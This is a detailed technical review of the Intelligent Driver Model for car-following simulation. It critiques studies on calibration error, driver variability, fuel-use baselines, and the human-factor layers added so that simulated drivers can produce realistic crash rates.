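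### The error that remains

Zhu and colleagues were content with a 19% error because they believed that errors of roughly 15% to 25% probably remain with any model, since part of driving is random. At most, this shows that the IDM is about as good as a car-following model can be. Whether an error of 3 metres matters depends on what the simulation is for.

They credit the claim to Brockfeld, Kühne and Wagner (2005), in *Calibration and Validation of Microscopic Traffic Flow Models*, who fitted models to detector readings from a multilane motorway and found errors of 14% to 16%. Evidence about individual drivers comes from an earlier paper with the same title, in which Brockfeld and Wagner (2003) used recordings of nine cars following a lead car around a Japanese test track. They fitted ten models, with between 3 and 14 parameters, to 36 pairs of cars. Fitting errors ranged from 9% to 24%,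 and models with more parameters did not necessarily do better. In testing, errors were mostly 12% to 30%. The researchers suggested that either the field needs much better models, or errors of this size "can probably not be suppressed" whichever model one uses.

The neural network in *Human-Like Autonomous Car-Following Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning* is not tied to any formula, but its error on Shanghai drivers was 18%, barely below the 19% that the IDM had achieved on a different sample.

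*Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-following Models* (2016) reports errors of only 8.3% to 12.5% for the IDM and a competing model on American motorway data. However, some of its error measures used speed, which is easier to match than the gap between vehicles. There is probably no fixed minimum error, because the percentage depends on the road, the recording and the error measure. The finding that replacing one reasonable model with another makes little difference has held up fairly well.

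Brockfeld and Wagner suggest that if such errors are unavoidable, it is because drivers differ from one another. Those differences can explain why settings from one recording fail on another, but not why a model tuned to a single driver still fits badly. The remaining error must come from noise in the data, factors the model leaves out, or drivers behaving inconsistently.

Kesting and Treiber give an example of the last of these. One of the Stuttgart drivers stopped behind another car at three red lights, leaving gaps of 1.39, 1.42 and 1.64 metres. The IDM has one standstill gap per driver, so it can't match all three. The best compromise is 1.46 metres, which still leaves a relative error of 7.9%.

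They conclude that variation within one driver accounts for a large part of the total error, but the three stops are not enough to establish this. The 7.9% applies to the time the car stood still, about 15% of the recording. Averaged over the whole recording in the same way, it comes to about 3%, while the model's relative error for this driver was 18%. Variation while the car is moving may well be larger, but the stops provide no evidence of that.

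If a driver's behaviour varies, a model with fixed settings reproduces roughly the average. A driver who usually keeps 20 metres but sometimes drifts to 12 is simulated as keeping about 20. This hardly matters for traffic flow, but a test of emergency braking should include the moments at 12 metres.

Fitting ordinary driving also reveals little about reaction time. When Kesting and Treiber delayed the simulated driver's responses, the fit did not improve. Short delays made no difference, and delays approaching the driver's time gap caused collisions. They infer that real drivers make up for their reaction time by anticipating. A driver who reacts at once and one who reacts late but anticipates well can therefore produce similar recordings, except when the car ahead does something unpredictable.

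### Using one driver's settings for another

Zhu and colleagues then used the IDM settings fitted to each driver to predict each of the other 41. The average error rose from 19% to 31%. Only five simulated collisions occurred across the 1,722 pairings of drivers, but no real driver had crashed in the recordings. The collisions may have occurred because some fits put the standstill gap at 10 centimetres, the lowest value the search allowed, which leaves almost no margin when a car stops.

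In the Stuttgart recordings, swapping settings between drivers had uneven effects. The model's error for one driver's recording was 13% with that driver's own settings, but 27% and 41% with those of the other two drivers.

The effect was much weaker on the Japanese test track, where Brockfeld, Kelpin and Wagner (2004), in *Performance of car following behaviour in microscopic traffic flow models*, found that a driver's own settings predicted only slightly better than another driver's. Drivers following a prescribed pattern in a column of cars probably have less chance to differ than drivers on a Shanghai expressway.

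Many simulations give every car the same settings. This worked in the study of German motorway jams, but a safety test needs the variation between drivers. In Shanghai, the middle 90% of fitted values for the desired time gap T ran from 0.36 to 1.43 seconds. At 20 metres per second, that is a range of 7 to 29 metres, before adding the standstill gap. If every simulated driver has the average T of 0.88 seconds, a merging automated vehicle will always find about 18 metres, and the test will never include a driver who leaves only 7.

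Zhu and colleagues recommend simulating a mix of driver types. The neural network study offers some support for this, because settings transferred better between drivers of similar style. A network trained on one aggressive driver had an average error of 20% on other aggressive drivers and 24% on conservative ones.

In Shanghai, measuring each setting directly instead of fitting it made the predictions worse. The average time gap in steady following was 1.80 seconds, about twice the fitted T. Some difference is expected, because the standstill gap is added to vT and lengthens the measured time gap, especially at low speed. More worrying for safety work, the fitted comfortable deceleration had almost no correlation (−0.07) with the same driver's hardest braking.

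### How often drivers keep the model's desired gap

The formula's desired gap, s∗, can be read as a safe distance. In *Safety-Oriented Calibration and Evaluation of the Intelligent Driver Model*, Adjenughwure, Tejada and colleagues (2024) found that drivers kept at least this distance for 38% to 90% of driving time. These percentages do not measure how accurately the model predicts driving.

The researchers used 3,395 drone recordings of a Dutch motorway and 136 recordings from a driving simulator. They fitted the model to each recording, then used the fitted settings and the driver's actual speed and closing speed to calculate s∗ at every moment. A moment counted as compliant if the actual gap was at least s∗, the actual time gap was at least T, and the actual speed was no higher than the desired speed. Each published percentage is the median share of compliant moments across a set of recordings.

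The lowest figure, 38%, comes from the drone data and a variant called the IDM+. The original formula adds its free-road and gap terms, while the IDM+ uses only the more restrictive of the two. For the original IDM, the median was between 55% and 58% in the drone data and 65% in the simulator.

Adjenughwure and colleagues suggest using the IDM to simulate safer drivers and the IDM+ for less safe ones. But they fitted both models to the same people, so much of the difference probably comes from the formulas. In steady traffic below the desired speed, an IDM+ car settles exactly at s∗. A real driver whose gap varies around that value will be below it about half the time, however good the fit. An original IDM car travelling at 100 km/h, with a desired speed of 120 km/h, settles at a gap 39% longer than s∗, so a driver's gap can vary a good deal around that value without falling below s∗.

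The 90% figure needs even more care, because the researchers obtained it by changing the calibration so that the search also had to match the desired gap. The resulting "comfortable" deceleration was typically 6 m/s², the highest value allowed, which the researchers themselves describe as closer to emergency braking. A driver who brakes that hard needs less room when closing in on another car, so s∗ shrinks and the same recorded gap is more likely to exceed it. Compliance therefore rose because the required distance fell, with no change in the recorded driving.

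Even so, the new settings matched the recorded gaps slightly better than the old ones. Settings based on very different assumptions about how hard a person is willing to brake can therefore all fit the data closely, and those assumptions matter a great deal in an emergency.

Adjenughwure and colleagues conclude that drivers either overestimate their braking ability or accept some risk. This is plausible, but drivers who watch the traffic beyond the car ahead might also follow more closely than s∗ without taking the risk the formula implies. The percentages are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and they depend on the assumption, which the researchers acknowledge, that the fitted settings are the driver's true ones.

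### Following an automated vehicle

A safety test needs a simulated human driver following the automated vehicle, and people may follow such a vehicle differently from how they follow one another. In *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026) studied this with 47 drivers in a simulator at Delft University of Technology.

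Each driver made four trips. The other vehicles looked either automated or ordinary. Before the final stretch of each trip, they drove either like automated vehicles, keeping strict speeds and constant time gaps, or more like people. The final stretch was a single-lane road, where the driver followed a lead car that differed between scenarios only in appearance. The researchers fitted the IDM separately to each trip.

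The median desired time gap was 0.45 seconds shorter when the vehicles looked automated and drove in the automated style than when they looked ordinary and drove like people. The gap was 0.18 seconds shorter when only their appearance was automated, and it hardly changed when only their driving style was. The differences between the four scenarios were not statistically significant (p = 0.56), although the paper's summary lists shorter time gaps among its results.

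The evidence is better for the standstill gap, which was about 1.3 metres smaller behind a vehicle that looked automated, or 1.6 metres with the IDM+. But the researchers tested 14 effects on each of five settings, so a few p-values of 0.03 to 0.05, like the ones here, could arise by chance. Age had a clearer effect on the desired time gap, which was 0.87 seconds longer for drivers over 70 than for drivers under 45.

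Reddy and colleagues describe earlier studies with conflicting results. In data from Waymo's vehicles, people followed automated vehicles 2.23 seconds behind and human-driven ones 2.38 seconds behind. In a field test, drivers who trusted automated vehicles followed them more closely and sceptics kept further back, but only when they could recognise the vehicles as automated. In another simulator, drivers on a motorway kept longer gaps when they were among automated vehicles, even though these looked like any other car.

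Settings fitted to all-human traffic may therefore be wrong for the driver behind an automated vehicle, but these results are too uncertain to correct them. A shorter gap would matter most when the automated vehicle stops unexpectedly. Reddy and colleagues cite a study of real crashes in which the most common collision between automated and human-driven vehicles was a person driving into the back of a stationary automated one. Drivers in the standard IDM start braking at once, so a simulation would miss most such crashes even if its time gaps were exactly right.

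## A simulated human smoother than adaptive cruise control

The Shanghai fits measured how well the IDM reproduced the gap to the car ahead, but a simulated driver can keep roughly the right gap while accelerating and braking quite differently from a person. That difference matters for any study that compares automated and human driving on comfort or fuel use.

Mu, Jahedinia and Park (2023), in *Does the Intelligent Driver Model Adequately Represent Human Drivers?*, also examined the use of the pedals. They used NGSIM, a public set of American traffic recordings that gives each car's position and speed every tenth of a second. They picked 20 pairs of cars, one following the other, from a 640-metre stretch of the US-101 freeway in Los Angeles. They fitted the IDM to each follower's speed and time gap, then simulated the IDM behind the recorded leader. In a separate run, they replaced the IDM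 with adaptive cruise control (ACC) set to the same time gap. Their ACC was a simple controller that accelerates in proportion to the error in the gap and to how fast that error is changing.

The human drivers and the IDM had similar mean speeds (12.95 and 12.91 metres per second) and mean gaps (22.4 and 21.7 metres), but their accelerations differed much more. The table also includes two larger comparisons from the same paper and a modified IDM whose time gap varies.

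| | Human drivers | IDM | ACC | IDM with varying time gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard deviation of acceleration (m/s²)** | | | | |
| 20 pairs | 1.07 | 0.49 | 0.55 | – |
| 533 pairs | 1.12 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 1.11 |
| 100 pairs not used in calibration | 1.24 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 1.03 |
| **Estimated fuel per trip (ml)** | | | | |
| 20 pairs | 64.9 | 45.4 | 48.6 | – |
| 533 pairs | 60.5 | 38.8 | 41.5 | 61.4 |
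| 100 pairs not used in calibration | 44.5 | 24.6 | 26.7 | 39.1 |

On the first 20 pairs the IDM used 30% less fuel than the people it stood in for, and 7% less than the ACC.

### How a good fit can miss acceleration

If a driver's speed oscillates between 12.7 and 13.3 m/s every two seconds, the acceleration swings between +0.94 and −0.94 m/s², but the car stays within 10 centimetres of where it would be at a steady 13 m/s. A model that leaves out this oscillation therefore matches the driver's speeds and gaps almost as well as one that includes it, even though its acceleration is zero throughout.

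Least-squares fitting even favours the smoother model, because it compares the simulated and real drivers moment by moment. If the simulated driver wavers as much as the real one but at different moments, both drivers' deviations add to the error, and the squared error is twice what it would be if the simulated driver didn't waver at all.

### A time gap that varies

Mu and colleagues attribute much of the smoothness to the fixed time gap, T. When they varied the IDM's settings at random, T had by far the most influence on how well the model matched a driver. But they measured the match by speed and time gap, which had not revealed the problem, so this result does not show that T matters most for acceleration.

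Their remedy gives the simulated driver a new desired time gap, T, every tenth of a second. The values come from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of that driver's recorded time gap, and T may change by at most 0.1 seconds per step. A change of 0.1 seconds is sizeable, because at 13 metres per second, with the average fitted settings, it immediately changes the acceleration by about 0.35 m/s².

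On the 533 pairs, the modified model very closely matched the human drivers' acceleration and fuel use. The 100 pairs not used for calibration came from the same road but were a harder test, because the model had to draw each driver's mean and variance from distributions fitted to the other recordings. On these, its fuel use was 12% too low, compared with 45% too low for the standard IDM.

However, the modification made the variation in the gap less realistic. On the unused pairs, the standard deviation of the gap was 3.3 metres for both the human drivers and the standard IDM, but 2.7 metres for the modified IDM. The modified model probably adds rapid fluctuations without the slower drift of real drivers. It also counts some variation twice, because a recorded time gap changes partly as the leader speeds up and slows down, and an IDM with a fixed T already reproduces some of that. Mu and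 colleagues leave the size and direction of the changes to future research, along with stopping and catching up.

### Earlier ways of making the model uneven

The idea that drivers vary their time gap was at least nine years old. In *Traffic experiment reveals the nature of car-following*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2014) had 25 drivers follow one another along a 3.2-kilometre road in Hefei, with a satellite positioning device in every car. One driver travelling at a nearly constant 25 km/h stayed about 15 metres behind the car ahead for a while, then let the distance grow to more than 30 metres. At around 41 km/h, the same driver's distance ranged from 15 to 40 metres. Either drivers don't care much about the exact gap while the speeds match, or their preferred gap changes as they drive.

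Jiang and colleagues built the second explanation into the IDM. Their simulated driver keeps one value of T for about seven seconds on average, then draws another between 0.5 and 1.9 seconds. This reproduced how speed fluctuations grew along the line of 25 cars, which the original formula gets wrong. But at 41 km/h, a sudden switch from the shortest time gap to the longest makes the car brake at 5.7 m/s², even though nothing has happened on the road. Matching speeds is therefore not enough for a study of comfort or fuel use. A follow-up, *Common feature of concave growth pattern of oscillations* (2016), also examined acceleration, fuel use and emissions along the line of cars.

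Treiber and Kesting (2017), in *The Intelligent Driver Model with Stochasticity*, kept T fixed and added randomness to the acceleration. One version adds random noise, typically enough to shift a car's speed by about 0.45 metres per second within one second. In the other, the driver holds the same acceleration until the formula's value differs from it by more than a random threshold of up to about 1 m/s². Such a driver goes 1 to 20 seconds without adjusting the pedals. The two versions had essentially the same effect on traffic.

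Treiber and Kesting's calibration avoids the preference for smooth drivers. They ran each simulation ten times and matched the standard deviation of each car's speed, so the model's speed had to vary by the right amount but didn't need to do so at the right moments. They also scaled the noise so that its effect hardly depends on the simulator's time step. The remedy by Mu and colleagues limits the change in T per step, so changing the time step would change the simulated driver's behavior unless the limit were rescaled.

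Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *On the calibration of stochastic car following models*, found little earlier work on fitting stochastic car-following models and proposed a method that beat two existing ones. They also found that fitting the gap does not always work better than fitting speed when the model includes randomness, although fitting the gap is the usual advice for the standard IDM.

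Adding noise to the model seems worthwhile. *Stochastic factors and string stability of traffic flow* (2022) compared three car-following models, including the IDM, with noisy versions of the same models, and the noisy versions predicted traffic better. Other researchers use data to estimate how much a driver varies. *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2022) estimates a probability distribution for the IDM's settings and draws from it in simulation. The model in *Markov Regime-Switching Intelligent Driver Model for Interpretable Car-Following Behavior* (2025) switches between several complete sets of settings as the driver's behaviour changes.

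### How far to trust the finding

Part of the difference between the humans and the IDM is surely measurement error. Small errors in recorded speed become large errors in acceleration, because acceleration is calculated from the change in speed over a very short time. Mu and colleagues smoothed the speeds over two-second windows, which kept the rate of change of acceleration below 15 m/s³. At that rate a car could go from steady driving to braking at 7.5 m/s² in half a second, so the limit rules out only the most implausible values. The remaining noise inflates the human drivers' figures for acceleration and fuel use. It affects the simulated cars less, because it enters their simulation only through the leader's recorded motion.

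Measurement noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the human drivers and the IDM. If the noise is independent of the real driving, it would have to make up nearly four-fifths of the variance in the recorded human accelerations for the drivers to have been as smooth as the IDM. The Hefei experiment, which did not rely on NGSIM, also found the IDM too smooth in the first cars behind a steady leader. The IDM is therefore probably smoother than human drivers, but it is uncertain by how much.

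Twenty pairs is a small sample, but the result held for the 533. The bigger concern is that all the drivers were on the same stretch of freeway in the same 15 minutes, at an average of about 45 km/h.

The comparison with ACC is weaker. A one-metre error in the gap changes the ACC's acceleration by 0.7 m/s², but changes the IDM's by about 0.26 m/s² at its average fitted settings. Two later papers from the same group set the ACC's response to 0.3 and 0.4 m/s². A gentler setting in 2023 might well have made the ACC smoother than the IDM.

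Production systems differ from this controller, sometimes for the worse. *openACC* (2020) describes a test in which five cars drove a route in one direction under manual control and returned with ACC switched on in the middle three. Those three needed 2.7% to 20.5% more energy at the wheels with ACC than with their human drivers. The direction of travel may account for some of the difference. However, *Energy-based Assessment and Driving Behavior of ACC Systems and Humans Inside Platoons* (Apostolakis, Makridis and colleagues, 2023) also reports that energy use rose from car to car along a line of ACC vehicles, but not with human drivers.

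Mu and colleagues call it "not logical" for a simulated human to beat ACC, but on this evidence real humans sometimes do. The case against the IDM should rest on how much it differs from the recorded drivers, a difference large enough to make the case without a comparison to ACC. Adjusting a human baseline until the automated vehicle outperforms it would also be circular. The 2023 paper comes close to this when it treats the modified IDM's performance being "worse than the ACC system as expected" as a point in the model's favour.

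### What a smooth baseline does to a comparison

The choice of baseline can reverse a result. In the 20 pairs, the ACC used 25% less fuel than the recorded humans but 7% more than the IDM. A researcher who compared the ACC only with the IDM would conclude that it uses more fuel than human drivers.

Ard, Guo and colleagues (2020) ran into the same problem with a real car in *Energy and Flow Effects of Optimal Automated Driving in Mixed Traffic*. They drove a Mazda on a test track in computer-simulated traffic and measured its fuel use under different controllers. Two of these represented human drivers, the IDM and the Wiedemann model used in VISSIM. Under their automated controller, working without radio contact with other cars, the Mazda used 2.24 litres of fuel, 12% less than under the Wiedemann model and 3% more than under the IDM.

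The IDM achieved its economy by keeping a longer average gap, 59 metres against 28 for the Wiedemann driver. Ard and colleagues judged this spacing unacceptable for traffic flow. The formula printed in their paper lacks the square on the gap term, which would lengthen the gaps further if the car ran that version. The automated controller beat both baselines on two standard test cycles. No people took part, for safety reasons, so the experiment cannot show which simulated human was closer to a real one.

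Safety comparisons have the same problem. If the simulated human drivers never crash, an automated vehicle that crashed even once in a million kilometres would look less safe than a human.

When the IDM also simulates the surrounding traffic, the automated vehicle can appear more comfortable, economical and safe than it would among real drivers, because it is easy to follow a leader that never brakes abruptly. A study that uses the IDM for both the traffic and the human baseline may still understate the vehicle's advantage over a human driver, because there is less uneven driving for it to smooth out.

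One way to avoid the problem is to use recorded human driving as the baseline. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) uses the trajectories measured in Hefei to estimate the extra fuel use and emissions that commercial automated following would cause in the same conditions.

### What recent studies do

Most recent mixed-traffic studies still simulate human drivers because recorded drivers cannot react. According to *When Context Is Not Enough* (2025), researchers often run car-following models with settings that change little or not at all during a simulation.

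A common response is to make the drivers differ. *Direct Data-driven Predictive Control* (2026), a study of fuel-saving control, gives its IDM drivers different time gaps, based on a calibration to NGSIM, and keeps the other five settings constant. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026) mixes drivers with different fixed time gaps in set proportions. The population becomes more varied, but each driver is still as smooth as before.

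*Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) bases the IDM's settings more closely on evidence. It fits the model to large sets of human and automated trajectories, then relates the fitted values to the state of the traffic and to the types of the leading and following vehicles.

Mu, Zhang and Park (2026), in *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane-Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic*, use conservative, normal and aggressive drivers, with time gaps of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 seconds and other settings to match. They took the profiles from the literature and added a reaction delay of 0.8 seconds, citing an earlier paper of their own that gives 0.9. To check robustness, they shifted all the drivers' settings by up to 10%, and their main results changed by well under 5%. This suggests that small errors in the settings matter little, but the fitted time gaps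 in Shanghai differed fourfold between drivers, and changing the settings does not test whether the IDM itself represents human driving well. The paper does not compare the simulated drivers with recorded ones.

The earlier paper, *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning* (Mu, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025), cites the 2023 finding as a reason to change the IDM, but uses a reaction delay and errors in judging distance and speed instead of the varying time gap. The researchers chose a delay of 0.9 seconds after trying several values on 100 NGSIM pairs. They give no figures for the fit, so it is unclear whether the modified IDM's acceleration or fuel use is any closer to a human driver's.

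One of the additions may push the bias the other way. When the time to collision falls below 3.6 seconds, the simulated driver brakes at 8 m/s². A car 7 metres behind its leader and closing at 2 metres per second meets that condition, although braking at 0.3 m/s² would be enough to avoid contact. If such moments are frequent, the simulated drivers will look rougher than people, and an automated vehicle will seem more comfortable by comparison. The same rule switches off the reaction delay, so the simulated driver reacts instantly just when a late reaction would be most likely to cause a crash.

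## Adding human error so that the model can crash

The IDM responds instantly to exact information about the car ahead, so it avoids any collision that braking can prevent. This makes it unsuitable for counting crashes. One remedy is to keep the formula but give it slightly delayed and slightly inaccurate inputs, like a human driver's perceptions. Researchers have proposed many such additions over the past two decades, but they have usually shown them working only in a few examples with particular settings.

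Punzo, Iannelli and colleagues (2026), in *How do human factors affect the explanatory power of driver models?*, tested these additions harder. They built 800 versions of the IDM with different combinations of human failings and skills, fitted each version to recorded drivers, and counted how often it crashed. The best versions matched ordinary traffic much more closely than the plain formulas, but most of the fitted versions ran into the car ahead at least once every 1,000 km.

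### Five formulas and the layers on top

Punzo and colleagues started from five formulas for acceleration. Two are the original IDM and the IDM+, the variant that Adjenughwure and colleagues also tested. A third, from a 2013 textbook by Treiber and Kesting, makes the car settle at exactly the desired gap s∗, whereas the original leaves a larger gap at high speed. Tian and others refined that version in 2016 by adding a critical speed above which a driver closer than s∗ brakes at the comfortable deceleration b or harder.

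The remaining formula, the M-IDM, is new. It uses the original IDM when the gap is at least the desired gap s∗ and Tian's rule when the gap is shorter. With the settings from 2000, a driver who matches the leader's speed at 30 m/s has a desired gap of 50 metres. If the actual gap is 45 metres, the driver brakes at 0.65 m/s² under the original IDM. Under the M-IDM, the driver brakes at 0.17 m/s² if the critical speed is above 30 m/s and at 1.67 m/s² if it is below.

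To each formula the researchers added up to four layers.

| Layer | What it changes | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Perception delay, with or without anticipation in time | The driver responds to an earlier situation, and may extrapolate it to the present | 5 |
| Perception error | The driver misjudges the gap, the closing speed and the car's own speed | 4 |
| Anticipation in space | The driver watches up to three vehicles ahead instead of one | 2 |
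| Adaptation | The driver's desired gap changes with the difficulty of the task, or at random | 4 |

The options can be combined freely, which gives 5 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 160 versions of each formula and 800 in all.

The delay can be absent, fixed or variable, and a driver with a delay may or may not extrapolate, which makes five options. A driver who extrapolates from a gap of 30 metres seen one second ago, closing at 5 metres per second, assumes that the gap is now 25 metres. This works well unless the leader changes speed within that second.

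Perception errors multiply the true value by a factor, so a factor of 1.2 makes a 30-metre gap look like 36 metres. The factor can be constant, vary with the driver's awareness, or drift at random. The random version comes from the Human Driver Model, which Treiber and colleagues published in 2006. Its errors persist over time, so a driver who underestimates a distance now will probably still underestimate it a second later.

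Awareness depends on workload, which rises as the time gap shrinks. Workload is e^(−h/h₀) divided by the driver's capacity, where h is the time gap and h₀ is a setting. With h₀ at 2 seconds and a capacity of 0.5, the workload is 0.74 at a time gap of 2 seconds and 1.56 at half a second. When workload exceeds a critical level, awareness falls, the delay lengthens and the misjudgements change. An adaptation layer can counteract this by making an overloaded driver want a longer time gap. Adaptation can also draw new time gaps at random, much as Jiang and colleagues did to explain the uneven driving in Hefei.

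### Comparing the formulas one recording at a time

Researchers usually rank car-following models by their errors over a whole set of drivers, as Zhu and colleagues did in Shanghai. Punzo and colleagues call this "fundamentally flawed", because the differences between drivers hide the differences between models. Suppose one model has errors of 5%, 15% and 40% on three drivers, and another has 6%, 17% and 42%. On a plot, the two sets of errors would overlap almost completely, even though the first model is better for every driver.

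They therefore treated each recording as a separate test for comparing the models. The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory gains support when it survives tests it could have failed. To compare margins across recordings, they subtracted the lowest error on a recording from each model's error, then divided by the difference between the median error and the lowest. If five models have errors of 10%, 12%, 14%, 15% and 30%, the model at 12% scores 0.5 and the one at 30% scores 5. Using the median rather than the highest error in the divisor keeps one very bad model from making the others look alike.

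The 109 recordings came from a freeway in the United States, motorways in Germany and an expressway in Japan. Each lasted at least 30 seconds and showed a car following others. Neither that car nor any of the three vehicles ahead of it changed lanes. The table shows how often each formula, without any added layers, had the lowest and the highest error.

| Formula | United States (35): best / worst | Germany (40): best / worst | Japan (34): best / worst | All (109): best / worst |
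|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 3 / 14 | 1 / 20 | 6 / 10 | 10 / 44 |
| IDM+ | 7 / 6 | 5 / 6 | 6 / 4 | 18 / 16 |
| Improved IDM (Treiber and Kesting) | 0 / 13 | 2 / 11 | 1 / 15 | 3 / 39 |
| Improved IDM (Tian) | 5 / 2 | 12 / 0 | 4 / 5 | 21 / 7 |
| M-IDM | 20 / 0 | 20 / 3 | 17 / 0 | 57 / 3 |

The IDM's poor result here is compatible with its first place in Shanghai. There it was compared mostly with unrelated models, whereas here it was compared with refined versions of itself, and a formula can come last on a recording by a small margin. When Punzo and colleagues plotted the raw errors in the usual way, the five formulas looked very similar. On the German recordings, however, the IDM was often worst by a wide margin.

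The M-IDM's success is unlikely to be due to its one additional setting, the critical speed, although extra settings usually improve a fit. Tian's formula has the same extra setting and was best on only 21 recordings, and the critical speed had very little influence on the error.

In Punzo and colleagues' comparison of five formulas, the IDM ranked last on accuracy but first on robustness. To measure robustness, they varied the driver's settings and the leader's trajectory together and calculated how much of the variation in error involved the trajectory. This share was smallest for the IDM, with the M-IDM second. They infer that the IDM's accuracy depends least on what the leader does. But the share can also be small because the settings cause a great deal of variation, so the result does not mean that the IDM would predict an unfamiliar situation well.

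### What the layers add to the fit

The added layers improved the fit considerably. For the M-IDM, Punzo and colleagues measured the 85th percentile of the scaled error across recordings. Watching several vehicles ahead reduced it by 20% and needed only two more settings. The best form of perception error reduced it by 34%, and a variable delay with extrapolation by 32%, each with ten more settings. Random time gaps reduced it by 27% with six more. All four layers together reduced it by 81%.

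The preferred version combines the M-IDM with a variable delay, extrapolation, variable misjudgements, attention to three vehicles and a time gap that lengthens under high workload. It adds 17 settings for human factors to the M-IDM's seven. The recordings used to choose these 24 values lasted on average 40 seconds in Germany, 50 in the United States and 131 in Japan. The usual advice is to use recordings of at least 300 seconds for the plain IDM, which has six settings.

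A version with so many settings can fit well by chance when there is so little recorded driving. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that validation errors would be more informative, but the recordings were too short to split between calibration and validation. They also noticed that three otherwise identical versions of Tian's formula received the same score despite having quite different adaptation rules, which may be a sign of overfitting.

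This makes the 81% hard to interpret, but it does little to weaken the comparison of the five plain formulas, since those have six or seven settings each.

### A collision every 1,000 kilometres

Punzo and colleagues first checked whether each version could crash at all by simulating a leader that brakes at 9 m/s² from steady following to a standstill. They drew the follower's settings independently from wide ranges, so many of the simulated drivers resembled no real person. The number of crashes therefore means little, but they rejected any version that never crashed as unsuitable for safety studies.

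To estimate a crash rate, they placed simulated followers behind leaders from the recordings. This time they drew the settings from a distribution based on the calibrated values, which kept the correlations between settings. For example, a driver with a short time gap would tend to have the other settings that usually accompanied one in the fits. The two tests took 17.9 billion simulated drives.

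Most of the fitted versions had 100,000 or more rear-end collisions per 100 million km. At a rate of 100,000, a person who drove 15,000 km a year would hit the car ahead 15 times in that year. The rate measured on the largest Italian motorway network between 2017 and 2021 was roughly ten collisions per 100 million km, about four orders of magnitude lower.

The simulated drivers spent every kilometre behind another car and could not swerve, while the Italian figure includes driving on an empty road and probably misses many light bumps. These differences inflate the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain a factor of 10,000. The real drivers who followed these same lead cars also had essentially no collisions in the recordings.

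Versions with only an adaptation layer had the opposite problem. Some crashed in the emergency-braking test but never behind the recorded leaders.

Crashes simulated from everyday traffic also tend to be too mild, so correcting their rate would not be enough. *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology (Olleja, 2026), describes an experiment with highD, the drone recordings that also supplied Punzo and colleagues' German data. Olleja and two co-authors chose moments when a leader braked and replaced the follower with a simulated driver who never reacted. Even these crashes were less severe than the real ones in a German accident database. The difference is exaggerated because the database contains only crashes that injured someone. But the recorded leaders also seldom braked hard, and in more than half of the real crashes the follower caught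 up with a vehicle that was not braking, a type of crash the experiment could not produce.

### Why watching more cars caused more crashes

Collision rates were highest in versions where the driver watches several vehicles ahead. Adding this feature raised the rate roughly tenfold, although it should help a driver notice trouble early.

The likely cause is that the layer replaces the gap to the car ahead with a weighted average of that gap and the gaps between the next few cars. Suppose the driver is 10 metres behind the car ahead, that car is 20 metres behind a second, and the second is 60 metres behind a third that is pulling away. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 23 metres, so the driver behaves as if the car ahead were 23 metres away instead of 10.

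Punzo and colleagues reached this explanation by inspecting the formula. It is convincing, but it applies to only one way of modelling anticipation. The Human Driver Model instead calculates a separate braking response to each vehicle ahead and adds the responses together, so a distant car that pulls away cannot cancel the response to a near one. It also shortens the desired time gap and the standstill gap by up to 22% to keep the usual following distance unchanged.

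In that model, traffic was safer when drivers watched more of the cars ahead. Treiber and colleagues simulated a line of 100 cars behind a leader that slowed gently from 15.3 to 14 metres per second. When drivers watched only the car directly ahead, the disturbance died out if their reaction time was no longer than 0.8 seconds. When they watched five cars, that limit rose to 1.3 seconds. They collided only when their reaction time exceeded 1.8 seconds, longer than the 1.68-second time gap between cars.

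This test does not show that the 2006 model would have a realistic crash rate. The leader braked at only 0.7 m/s² for about two seconds, and the drivers made no errors of judgement, whereas elsewhere in the study they misjudged distances by about 5%. Still, the contrast suggests that the problem is how the newer layer averages the gaps, not the idea that drivers look ahead. It also shows how a better fit can mislead, since the same layer had reduced the everyday error by 20%.

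### Why a better fit can make crashes more likely

In Punzo and colleagues' two best versions of the model, the settings that most influenced the everyday error also differed most between simulated drivers who crashed and those who did not. Constant misjudgements of speed and distance stood out in both respects.

Comparing two drivers who follow a car at 20 metres per second, again with the settings from 2000, shows how this might happen. One judges distances correctly and wants a time gap of 1.3 seconds. The other wants 1.6 seconds but sees every gap as 20% longer than it is. Both settle about 30 metres behind the leader, so they look the same in a recording of steady traffic. If the leader is suddenly 5 metres per second slower, the accurate driver brakes at 3.7 m/s² and the other at 2.8 m/s².

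Calibrating on steady traffic alone does not favour an accurate driver, so the program will select a misjudgement if it improves the fit even slightly. The constant factor was also allowed a very wide range, from 0 to 2, so the calibrated driver could see twice the real gap or fail to notice the closing speed at all.

Punzo and colleagues conclude that making the model's crash rate more realistic must worsen its fit to everyday driving. They recommend treating calibration as a Pareto problem, which means finding the settings at which improving either one would worsen the other, and then choosing among them.

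The recommendation is sensible, but the evidence for an unavoidable conflict is weaker than they suggest. The same settings influence both outcomes, but the two outcomes may not require different values. To show a conflict, one would have to fit the model to both aims at once and measure how much everyday accuracy is lost with each reduction in crashes. The loss might be small. Adjenughwure and colleagues found that very different assumptions about comfortable braking fitted the same drivers about equally well, which suggests that a researcher could often choose safer settings without losing much accuracy.

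The harder problem is the lack of recorded collisions. A target crash rate could not replace them, because many wrong models could match a single number. Punzo and colleagues call for open recordings of both the inside of the car and the surrounding traffic.

Realistic traffic flow is no substitute for such data, as the simulated jams on German motorways showed. In simulations of 20-car columns, the preferred version agreed well with the measured capacity of all three roads, while the plain M-IDM overestimated it on two. Punzo and colleagues count this in favour of the preferred version, although its crash rate is unrealistic.

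### Glances away from the road

None of the 800 versions includes a driver who is looking away when the leader brakes. Delays in these models grow with workload, which depends on the time gap. A simulated driver with plenty of room therefore stays alert, even though real drivers also read messages and adjust the radio on quiet roads.

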